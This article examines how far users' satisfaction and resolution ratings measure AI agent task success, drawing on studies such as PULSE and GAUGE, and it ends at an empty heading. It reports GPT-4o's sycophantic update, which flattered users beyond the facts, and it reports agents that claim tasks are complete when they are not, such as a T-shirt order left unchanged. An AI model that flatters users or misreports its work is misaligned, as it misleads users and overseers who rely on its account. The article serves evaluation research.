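# How far users' own reports can be trusted as a measure of AI agent success

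## How a success rate is built from users' answers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as sending a refund, moving an appointment or editing a program. Many companies that deploy agents estimate how often the agents succeed by showing users a short survey when the conversation ends. Some users answer, and others close the window. The self-reported success rate is the percentage of answering users who say the agent did the job or who give a rating that the company counts as success. This differs from task success, which means that the user actually got what they needed.

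Suppose an agent finishes 10,000 tasks in a month, and the company asks users whether the agent solved their problem. It gets 500 answers, 425 of them "yes", and reports 85% success. A reader will take 85% to be the success rate across all 10,000 tasks, but it is only the share of the 500 answers that were "yes".

Companies ask users partly because many tasks are hard to test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They found that a team with a programming agent can compile the code and run tests, while a team with an insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when money goes missing or a patient's approval comes late. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluate their agents,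 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (they could choose more than one). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent.

The 74% covers domain experts and operators as well as end users, and the questionnaire's options under that heading were methods such as expert review, not satisfaction surveys. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Human judgement clearly plays a large part in evaluating deployed agents, but the survey doesn't show how much of it comes from customers tapping a feedback button.

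### The questions companies ask

The simplest instrument is a thumbs up or thumbs down with no words. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* explains that users can click one under each response in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. Users decide for themselves whether they are rating the facts, the tone or the speed. Each rating also applies to only one reply, so in a task that took six replies, a user may give the third a thumbs up and leave the rest unrated. Microsoft tells builders not to confuse these ratings with the optional rating of one to five stars for the whole conversation.

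Ratings of a whole interaction usually feed a customer satisfaction score (CSAT), which is either the share of ratings that are positive or the average rating. The wording varies, but none of the following three examples refers to whether the task got done. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, uses "How would you rate the support you received?", with a scale that begins at "Very unsatisfied". Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, offers five ratings from Terrible to Amazing. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, see "How is Claude doing this session?", which Anthropic's *Data usage* calls "a simple product satisfaction metric".

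A resolution question asks the user, usually in yes-or-no form, whether the agent solved the problem. Microsoft's *Measure success*, a training exercise for people who build agents, gives the default in Copilot Studio as "Did that answer your question?" Of the ways to collect users' reports, this type of question comes closest to measuring task success, though the default wording suits an agent that gives information better than one that carries out tasks.

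Ada's *CSAT survey configuration*, the settings guide of a company that sells customer service agents, describes several questions that a client can include in one survey. These are a satisfaction rating, a yes/no resolution question, a question about effort ("How easy was it to get the help you needed today?") and a question about loyalty to the client's company ("How likely are you to recommend us to a friend or colleague?"). Users answer the loyalty question from 0 to 10, and the Net Promoter Score is the percentage who choose 9 or 10 minus the percentage who choose 0 to 6. A customer whose coffee grinder arrived broken, and who got a refund after half an hour of typing, might honestly answer "yes" on resolution, 3 out of 5 on satisfaction and 4 out of 10 on recommending the shop, and only the "yes" would count as a success.

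### From a finished task to a percentage

The customer writes to the shop's agent to ask for a refund on the grinder. The agent replies that the money is on its way, and the conversation closes. The shop logs the task as complete.

Whether the customer then sees a survey depends on the settings. Ada shows it when a user who has sent at least one message closes the chat, or when a human representative leaves the conversation. Clients can also write rules that suppress it, and Ada's own example is a rule for cases where the handover to a representative failed to connect. That makes sense for a survey about the representative, because the customer never reached one. But applying the same rule to the survey about the AI agent would exclude customers who wanted more help and did not get it. With Fin, a client can have the survey appear after a positive message such as "Yes, that helped", after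 the customer goes quiet, or both. A client who picks only the positive messages is surveying people who have just said they were pleased. Similarly, by default in Microsoft's exercise, only users who confirm that the agent answered their question go on to the satisfaction rating, so the average satisfaction score leaves out everyone who said no.

Most people in the grinder customer's position may well ignore the survey even if they see it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of its responses, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. The 5% response rate in the 10,000-task example is therefore not unrealistically low. Small design choices also affect the count. In Ada's chat product, a survey with no compulsory questions saves each answer as the user taps it. If the client makes one question compulsory,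 answers are saved only when the user clicks Submit, so a score is lost if the user taps it and leaves. A low response rate does little harm unless the people who answer differ from those who don't on the thing the company is measuring. That difference causes nonresponse bias, which *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) treats as the normal condition of feedback on deployed language models.

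The answers themselves can also be wrong. The survey arrives within minutes but the refund takes days, so a customer who taps "yes" may be relying on the agent's word that the money is coming. Other users may report a success as a failure, and the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in the total. Suppose 400 of the 500 answered tasks succeeded. If 380 of those users say yes and 20 say no, while 45 of the 100 users with failed tasks also say yes, the total is 425. The reported rate of 85% is then only five points above the true rate of 80% for this group, even though nearly half the failures were counted as successes.

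A user's rating may be accurate but reflect something other than whether the agent succeeded. After a good rating, Ada's survey can offer the user a list of reasons: efficient chat, helpful resolution, knowledgeable support, friendly tone, easy to use, other. Only "helpful resolution" is about the outcome. A company that treats the rating as a success rate is therefore counting users who liked the tone together with users whose problem was solved.

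The agent can also affect what the user answers, either by wording the question or through its training. In *Can I Turn off Fin asking me (as an intercom user)*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a member of Fin's technical support team told Bujouves that Fin by default writes its own feedback question to suit the conversation, though clients can substitute theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users in a small trial before the launch had seemed to like the new version. But it was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them more than the facts warranted, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, and that it was one of several changes that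 may have combined to cause it.

The last step is to turn the answers into a single figure, and companies use different rules for this. A 3 out of 5 is a negative review at Ada and neutral at Microsoft. A 7 out of 10 is positive on Ada's satisfaction scale, but a 7 on the recommendation question adds nothing to the Net Promoter Score. Intercom reports positive ratings as a percentage of all ratings, which leaves out customers who gave no rating, while Microsoft reports an average out of five. For the same 500 ratings (300 fives, 125 fours, 40 threes, 15 twos and 20 ones), Intercom's method gives 85% and Microsoft's gives 4.34. Some vendors also count certain silent users as resolved.

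### Reliability and construct validity

Survey researchers call a measure reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same answer. Its construct validity is the degree to which it captures what people use it to measure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes construct validity as a central concern of the social sciences, where researchers must keep asking whether a questionnaire really measures "intelligence" or "morals", whereas computer scientists have tended to ask whether a system meets a predetermined metric. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem as social scientists and should borrow their tools.

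(Engineers use "reliability" for something else. When Pan and colleagues report it as the top challenge in building agents, they mean that the agent runs without failing.)

A success rate can be very reliable but have little validity. If the shop's agent never sent the refund but the customer still thinks it did, the customer will say "yes" at noon and again at one o'clock, because nothing has happened in between to change their mind. Similarly, a dashboard that reads 85%, 84% and 86% in three successive months shows that the procedure is stable, but the same people may be staying silent each month, and the same kind of failure may be going unnoticed.

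Validity also depends on what the company wants to know. A satisfaction score is a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy dealing with the agent, and the effect of a friendly tone should count towards it. That experience matters commercially and to the user, but it can easily differ from task success. An agent that asks for the account number four times may annoy the user and still cancel the subscription correctly, and a quick, charming agent may fail to cancel it.

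### What 500 answers leave open

Even setting aside mistaken answers, the company doesn't know how many of the 10,000 users would have said "yes" if all of them had replied, because it heard from only 500. The total would be 425 (4.25%) if all 9,500 silent users would have said "no", and 9,925 (99.25%) if they would all have said "yes". Without some assumption about the silent users, every value in that range fits the data equally well.

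The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general form. Write s for the unknown share of silent users who would have said "yes". The share among all users is then

0.85 × 0.05 + s × 0.95

and since s can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is exactly as wide as the missing share, here 95 percentage points. The company's 85% comes from setting s to 0.85, which is to assume that silent users are just like the ones who answered. If half of the silent users would have said "yes", the figure is 51.75%.

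This is a different problem from sampling error, and more data of the same kind will not cure it. Had the company picked 500 users at random and got an answer from each, the usual 95% margin of error would be about three points either way. With a million tasks and 50,000 answers that margin falls to about 0.3 points, and the range from 4.25% to 99.25% does not move at all. Only a higher response rate narrows it:

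| Response rate | "Yes" among those who answer | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 4.25% | 99.25% |
| 20% | 85% | 17% | 97% |
| 50% | 85% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% | 88% |

At this level of approval, about 59% of users have to answer before the data alone prove that a majority would say "yes".

Neither end of the 5% range is likely. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, repeated an old complaint in 1977 that such bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski replies that an honest analysis starts with the wide range, and that a researcher may then narrow it by adding assumptions, though stronger assumptions make the result less credible. The 85% figure rests on a strong assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random" and which Manski thinks is rarely credible outside an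 ideal randomized experiment. Users of an agent choose whether to answer, and their choice may depend partly on how the task went.

Even a full set of 10,000 answers would only give the share of users who say "yes". Estimating the task success rate from that share also requires an assumption about how well users can judge success. One view is that users are the best judges, because they know what they needed. Another is that somebody has to check the result directly, by inspecting the database or running the code, without relying on the user's opinion or the agent's own account. A third is that users' answers are biased, but companies can estimate the bias and correct for it.

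## The view that users are the best judges of success

Users usually know more about what they need than anyone else. A shop's database may show that an agent ordered a replacement coffee grinder, but only the customer knows that it was for a birthday on Saturday and that delivery on Monday is too late.

Writers on customer service have long held a strong version of this view. In *Five Imperatives for Improving Service Quality* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1990), Berry, Zeithaml and Parasuraman wrote that "customers are the sole judge of service quality", and that they judge it by comparing what they received with what they wanted. They described a hotel manager who dropped colour televisions for bathrooms from the budget after learning that no VIP guest had ever asked for one, and bought irons and ironing boards instead.

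To judge whether a request was met, users need to know what they wanted and what was done. A hotel guest who asks for an iron knows both, because she can look in the wardrobe. A customer who asks an agent for a refund knows that she wants the money back, but she can't see the shop's payment system. The best arguments for relying on users concern their knowledge of what they wanted.

### What an outside check can miss

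People rarely put everything they want into a request. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects agents, using seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version specifies everything, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. The researchers ran each version three times with each of 20 combinations of a language model and a harness (the software that manages the model's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in all. They scored every run against the full specification, including requirements they had kept from the agent.

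When the constraints were vague or missing, the agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. A company that checks only whether the work was finished would therefore miss most of the failures. In ordinary use, it may have no way to check compliance, because only the user knows the constraint.

The same benchmark also shows a limit to what users know. In one task, the agent must set a directory's access permissions, and it fails on compliance if it opens a forbidden credentials file, even if it sets the permissions correctly. A user who knew the file was off limits but checked only the permissions would have no reason to complain.

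Some tasks have no answer key. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a short holiday, making slides they would be willing to present, and working out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. Only the participant can judge whether they would present the slides. Most participants got through the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but they struggled with agents that sent too many messages or required their trust without giving them reason for it. Shome and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test whether people can direct and oversee an agent, as well as whether it can complete a task.

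Even in programming, where automatic tests exist, passing them may not be enough. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise after feedback.

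*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds that what matters most about a change to a program is "whether it meaningfully reduces the user's work". An agent can finish a job and still fail that test if the user had to watch it for an hour or clean up afterwards. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. A language model labelled what each writer valued and whether the writer's experience had met it. The experience did so in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did the task, 34.7% of posts about the money, time or effort it took, and 10.7% of posts about risk. People probably write about risk mainly when something has alarmed them, so these percentages don't show how often users in general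 are let down. The posts do show that users care about money, time, effort and risk, which a completion score leaves out.

### Satisfaction as the target: PARADISE

In the 1990s, researchers working on telephone dialogue systems had no principled way to decide, for example, whether a train timetable system that confirmed every detail and made fewer mistakes was better than one that skipped the confirmations and finished in half the time. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a formula that weighed accuracy against time and effort according to how satisfied users were.

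The researcher first gives each user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, along with a key that lists the correct details. Task success is the agreement between the key and the details that the user and the system actually exchanged, corrected for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of details that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by luck. With 79.5% matching and 7.9% expected by luck, κ is 0.777. The researcher also counts costs, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, and asks users in a survey how satisfied they were. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from success and costs:

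Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

N expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations from its average, so that all the measures share a common scale. The c's are the costs, and α and the w's are the weights. Once the researcher knows the weights, they can predict satisfaction for new dialogues without the survey.

Because this method treats user satisfaction as the target, a system that gets more tasks wrong can still score higher if it needs fewer repairs. Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users. System A was better at the task, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for system B. But A's dialogues averaged 27 repair utterances and B's only about 10, and users rated A at 2 and B at 3.5. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B came out ahead, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for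 statistical significance.

*Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) reports that most evaluation studies in the field follow PARADISE, and *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as still a common baseline. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), experiments found that PARADISE could predict ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users. Walker and colleagues had warned against applying the weights from one system or task to another.

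The researchers could measure success separately from satisfaction because they had written the scenarios and had an answer key. A company with an agent in public use has no answer key, so if it has only a satisfaction score, it must use that score to measure success too.

### The PULSE study

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, applied this view to modern agents on a large scale. They object that most developers of agent benchmarks assume full automation, in which the agent works alone on a well-specified task. Users of OpenHands, the open-source programming agent they studied, sent a median of 10 messages per session. Their framework, PULSE, compares versions of an agent by how users rate them.

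The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users who had opted in to data collection. Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window asked the user to "rate the agent's performance" from one to five stars. If a user gave several ratings in one session, the researchers averaged them. Users rated only about 5% of sessions (1,747), and the mean across these sessions was 4.07 stars.

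Each new conversation went to a randomly chosen version of the agent, so the same person might use several versions. Each comparison ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 rated sessions per version. Random assignment protects against one version getting easier tasks, but not against a version driving annoyed users away before they rate it. The remaining ratings would then make that version look better than it was.

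The choice of language model made the clearest difference. Users rated the agent 5.0% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 8.1%), and 6.9% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 (2.1% to 11.6%). Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%, and changing how the agent summarized long conversations had no significant effect.

These estimates use prediction-powered inference, which combines real ratings with a model's predictions for unrated sessions. With the real ratings alone, GPT-5's deficit was 7.5% and still significant. But the gap between the two Claude models was 3.9%, with an interval from −4.0% to 11.8%, so that result depends on the predictions.

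Chen and colleagues then sorted sessions by type of task and compared the ratings with results on seven programming-related benchmarks. The table shows the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, and a plus sign means GPT-5 did better.

| Type of task | Change in user ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automatic build and test runs | +24.1% | +28.9% |
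| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. One of those four was fixing underspecified issues, where benchmark results and user preferences would likely differ if users' knowledge of the goal makes them better judges.

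The paper's abstract calls this an "anti-correlation", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues report the correlation as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text, but the seven pairs of figures above give about +0.3, or roughly −0.35 without the row on build and test runs. Some rows may rest on as few as 35 ratings, and with only seven points, a correlation of −0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +0.7. The correlation of 0.66 for the two Claude models is hardly more certain. A safer conclusion is that GPT-5's large lead on the benchmarks did not carry over to users' ratings.

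### How well the ratings held up

Chen and colleagues checked whether rated sessions resembled unrated ones. They differed most in the number of messages, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. If someone picked one rated and one unrated session at random, the session from the group that tends to have more messages would have more of them about 66% of the time. The two groups were closer on the other recorded features, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that raters weren't doing wholly different work, but nobody knows how satisfied the silent users were. The difference in message count also matters because the researchers used that feature, among others, to predict satisfaction.

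A git push, which uploads code to a shared repository, and a git commit, which records changes in the project's history, often mark progress in programming. Ratings had a correlation of 0.117 with pushes and 0.101 with commits.

With 1,747 rated sessions, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.024, so both figures are more than four standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance. They are also small. Pushes account for about 1.4% of the variation in ratings and commits for about 1% (the squares of the correlations). If half of all sessions included a push, those sessions would be rated about 0.23 standard deviations higher on average than the rest, or roughly 0.3 of a star if the standard deviation is about 1.2 stars. These relationships are too weak for anyone to tell from a single rating whether the code was committed or pushed.

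Pushes are a poor measure of task success, so their weak correlation with ratings doesn't show that ratings have almost nothing to do with success. A user who wanted a bug explained has nothing to push, and another may push half-finished work just to keep a copy. Even if ratings tracked success perfectly, they would correlate with pushes only as strongly as success itself does. The correlation of 0.117 could therefore be low because ratings are a poor measure of success, because pushes are, or both. It shows that neither can simply replace the other, but it doesn't validate ratings as a measure of success.

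Unreliable individual ratings can still support a comparison of averages. If users misjudge at random, averaging hundreds of ratings will largely cancel the errors out. If they consistently reward something other than success, such as a quick or chatty style, more ratings will not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues did not model error in the ratings, so their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for this bias. They acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture the quality of an agent's work, and suggest adding measures of whether the agent resolved the issue.

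### When users and benchmarks disagree

A sceptic can take the same disagreement over GPT-5 as evidence against relying on users' ratings. For example, the researchers ran GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, so users may have waited longer for each reply and taken off a star for that reason.

Defenders of user ratings can reply that benchmarks have serious faults too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The share across all 500 problems is probably lower, since OpenAI had picked out the ones its model struggled with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit, which found that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Some tests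 required details that the prompt never mentioned. OpenAI traces many such faults to the tasks' origin in long exchanges between people working together on a project. Once a benchmark builder takes a request out of that exchange, nobody can ask the person who knew what it meant.

This weakens the benchmarks but doesn't make the ratings any better. Choosing between two measures that disagree requires a third, and PULSE's records are ambiguous. Only 45% of the GPT-5 sessions included a push, against 61% with Claude Sonnet 4, and users sent GPT-5 fewer messages (13.5 on average, against 19.2). Chen and colleagues suggest that users were giving up. But a language model that labelled the sessions found fewer misunderstandings with GPT-5 (18% against 28%) and fewer unfinished implementations (35% against 46%). It looked for these problems in the users' messages, and people who gave up early would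 have left fewer complaints. People who got what they wanted sooner would also have written less.

In a separate study, METR's maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than that of Anthropic's models, even though all the changes they compared had passed the tests. This makes it more likely that PULSE's users were reacting to something real in the code that automatic tests don't detect. The evidence is modest, because the study did not include Claude Sonnet 4 and covered about 60 changes per model.

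Both measures may also be accurate even when they disagree. An agent can be better at solving a fully specified problem alone but worse to work with when the problem changes as the user goes along. In that case, a company should pick the measure closer to how its customers use the agent.

Some developers still treat users as the judges of success but rely less on asking for their verdict. Wang and colleagues, who include three of the PULSE researchers, call user ratings subjective and noisy because they may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and may miss bugs the user finds only later. They instead use "code survival", the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged version. They could calculate it for only 4% of the stretches of work in their data. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, describes a similar "Keep Rate" in *Continually improving agent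 harness*. It also uses a language model to read the user's next message, and counts moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job. But a user who hasn't yet noticed a bug will also keep the code and move on.

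## The view that success must be checked against the world

People who take this view want an outcome check, which looks directly at the result of the agent's work. They can accept that users know best what they wanted, but they don't think a user's answer is good evidence of what the agent did. For the coffee grinder customer, the check is whether the refund reached their bank account, whatever they thought of the chat. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a user at the end of a conversation that their flight is booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, argues similarly that a conversation shows what the agent intended, while "the system tells you what actually happened".

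An outcome check also covers users who don't give feedback. The company that heard from 500 of its 10,000 users could look up all 10,000 tasks in its own records. The agent's manner doesn't affect the score, so a company can't raise it by making its agent more flattering.

Users often can't see the result when the survey arrives, and some agents report work as done when it isn't. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the result changes users' judgments. A language model played users with 44 invented personalities, who asked agents to do tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay on copies of real websites. The agent failed the site's outcome check in 800 runs. The simulated users judged the task done in 56% of these runs when the agent handed over its work, but in only 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Real people may react differently,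 but the drop suggests that much of the approval came from not knowing the result.

### How a check works

Most published outcome checks come from benchmarks. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer with a written goal. The agent gets a policy document, a database and tools for changing it. Sierra's *Benchmarking AI agents* explains that a program then compares the database after the conversation with the state it should be in.

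*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, requires an exact match between the actual and expected databases. The program writes both in the same standard form and computes a hash of each, a short code that changes if any character does. The agent passes if the hashes match. An agent that refunds the right amount but also alters the customer's address fails, and the same final state always gets the same verdict.

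A shop with real customers has no predefined answer key, so it must work out from each request what the end state should be. This is easy for "refund order 4471" but hard for "sort out my holiday".

### The GAUGE study

The best evidence that approval and outcome are separate quantities comes from *GAUGE*, a paper by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) at Amazon. Companies often choose between versions of an agent by having one language model play customers and another score the conversations, then releasing the version with the higher score. *GAUGE* tests whether those scores, and people's satisfaction, agree with what the agents achieved.

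The study used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its main set has about 3,700 conversations from 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers. For airline tasks, a program checked the final database and whether the agent had told the customer certain required facts. For retail tasks, a language model also judged some of what the agent said, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the runs where it applied.

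Three people then read 150 transcripts, 85 from retail tasks and 65 from airline tasks. They saw only what a customer would see, and did not know which version of the agent had produced each transcript or whether the task had succeeded. Each person rated every conversation from 1 to 7 on satisfaction and four other qualities. Their ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's α was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

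The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations, meaning it rated them at least 5. The agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 71%.

The figure of 57.5% sounds damning, but by itself it says little about satisfaction. If 57% of all the conversations failed, then 40 picked out of a hat would also contain about 23 failures. If only 5% had failed, ratings that were just as useless would have produced a satisfied group with 95% success, and they would have looked excellent. What matters is whether satisfied conversations failed less often than the others, and subtracting them from the sample's totals shows that they didn't:

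| Panel's verdict | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or more out of 7) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested the 57.5% against a limit of 20%, which they consider the highest acceptable figure for a sound measure. That test is much less informative, because even random ratings would exceed the limit in a sample with this many failures.

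The gap of 0.2 points in the table has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the 40 satisfied conversations don't rule out a modest benefit. The correlation between satisfaction and success is more informative because it uses all 150 conversations. It was −0.147, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to +0.01 if the transcripts count as independent, which leaves almost no room for a positive relationship in this sample. Ratings of clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return also correlated weakly with success, between −0.168 and +0.085.

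### Why a judge that sees the tool calls does better

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a rater. In the first, the model stood in for the customer, read only the visible conversation, and rated how the exchange felt. In the second, the model acted as a judge. It read the whole record, including the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls (commands sent to the company's systems), and scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task.

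In the main set, 40.2% of all conversations failed, compared with 20.0% of those the judge accepted. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The judge's AUC was 0.73, the stand-in's was 0.49, and the human panel's, on its own smaller sample, was 0.44.

If an agent tells a customer that it has rebooked a flight, the message looks the same whether or not the agent sent the right command. A judge that reads the tool calls can see the difference. But the judge was also told to score whether the problem was resolved, while the stand-in was told to rate a feeling, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence and how much from the different question.

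A judge is not a substitute for checking the database either. In one retail task, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right but left one order unchanged, and it said the changes were complete. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7 and the judge gave it 7. On the panel's 150 transcripts, 47.6% of the conversations that the main judge accepted had failed, only about ten percentage points below the failure rate for the whole sample.

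The judge was much better at ranking agents than at catching individual failures. Its ranking of the 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But when two configurations had success rates within ten points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). Companies often have to choose between versions that close. The main judge, a Claude model, also favoured agents built on Claude models by about 0.75 of a point out of 7, compared with a judge from OpenAI.

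### Broken agents and difficult customers

The researchers also deliberately weakened an agent to see who would notice. They ran twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same instructions and tools. Eight worked normally or nearly so, and succeeded about 65% of the time. The other four had severe limits on the length of their replies or the number of steps or errors allowed, and succeeded 5% of the time.

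One of the broken versions had to stop after six steps, so it never succeeded, yet the panel gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest score of all twelve. The other three broken versions scored between 2.69 and 3.12, below every working version. Those three had tight limits on the length of their replies, which can visibly cut a message off in the middle. The six-step version wrote good messages but didn't do the work. These averages are rough, with about a dozen transcripts per version, but they suggest that people notice bad text more readily than missing actions.

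A company's own log of finished conversations would not have helped much either. Of the 1,485 failures in the main set, 96.5% ended normally.

In another part of the study, the simulated customers had six personalities, from cooperative to impatient, while the facts of each request stayed the same. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with skeptical hagglers (38% for both), but satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. These ratings came from the language-model stand-in, not from the human panel. If real customers behave similarly, a change in the mix of customers could change average satisfaction. For example, if 30% of a shop's customers switched from the more satisfied type to the less satisfied one, the average would fall by 0.36 points with no change in what the agent got done. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to correct the judge's scores for personality,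 but the correction failed on personalities they had left out of the calculation.

### How far the finding reaches

The panel's members had no stake in the outcome, because the T-shirt orders they read about were fictional. They also had written instructions to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", with a reminder that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. A weak link between satisfaction and success is less surprising when raters have been asked to keep the two apart. A customer answering a survey as the chat closes also has only the conversation to go on, but cares about the result and may check it before answering.

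Bodhwani and colleagues selected the 150 transcripts by category, so the 57.3% failure rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail in general. The transcripts appear to come from the twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the paper gives panel scores for each of those versions but for none of the 25 configurations. If so, the human result covers only one model, including some versions that were deliberately broken. The researchers say nobody has tested whether the findings hold for live customers.

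In their figures for the 25 configurations, the ranking by the stand-in's average satisfaction and the ranking by success have a correlation of about 0.84. When agents differ greatly in ability, the better ones seem to get higher satisfaction scores. But the scores are a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds. One version of Mistral Large 3 and one of DeepSeek-V3.2 both averaged 5.62 out of 7, although the first succeeded 51% of the time and the second 78%.

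The stand-in's ratings of single conversations may also have been slightly informative. The conversations it found satisfying failed 32.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% overall, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC no better than guessing. When the researchers had a different company's model play the customers in the retail tasks, 69.8% of the satisfying conversations failed, compared with about 79% of all conversations in that test.

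The study's replication in mathematics tutoring has the same difficulty. The tutor got the answer wrong in 12 (38.7%) of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10. In one of these, the problem had 11 players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes but then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330, and the person rated it 10 out of 10. People can therefore rate a wrong answer highly, but these results don't show whether higher-rated conversations were more likely to be correct, because Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many of the other 19 graded conversations were wrong. The error rate across all 50 could be anywhere from 24% to 62%.

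In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and talk to the agent themselves. Afterwards they asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task, not how they felt about it. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If the first figure also excludes partial successes, people reported success about as often after a failure (71%) as after a pass (67%).

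This agrees with GAUGE's result and removes two of the objections to it, though the participants were still acting and had no money at stake. But Zhou and colleagues conclude that the database check fails to capture what people regard as success, so the same disagreement can count against the check.

### Whose goal the check encodes

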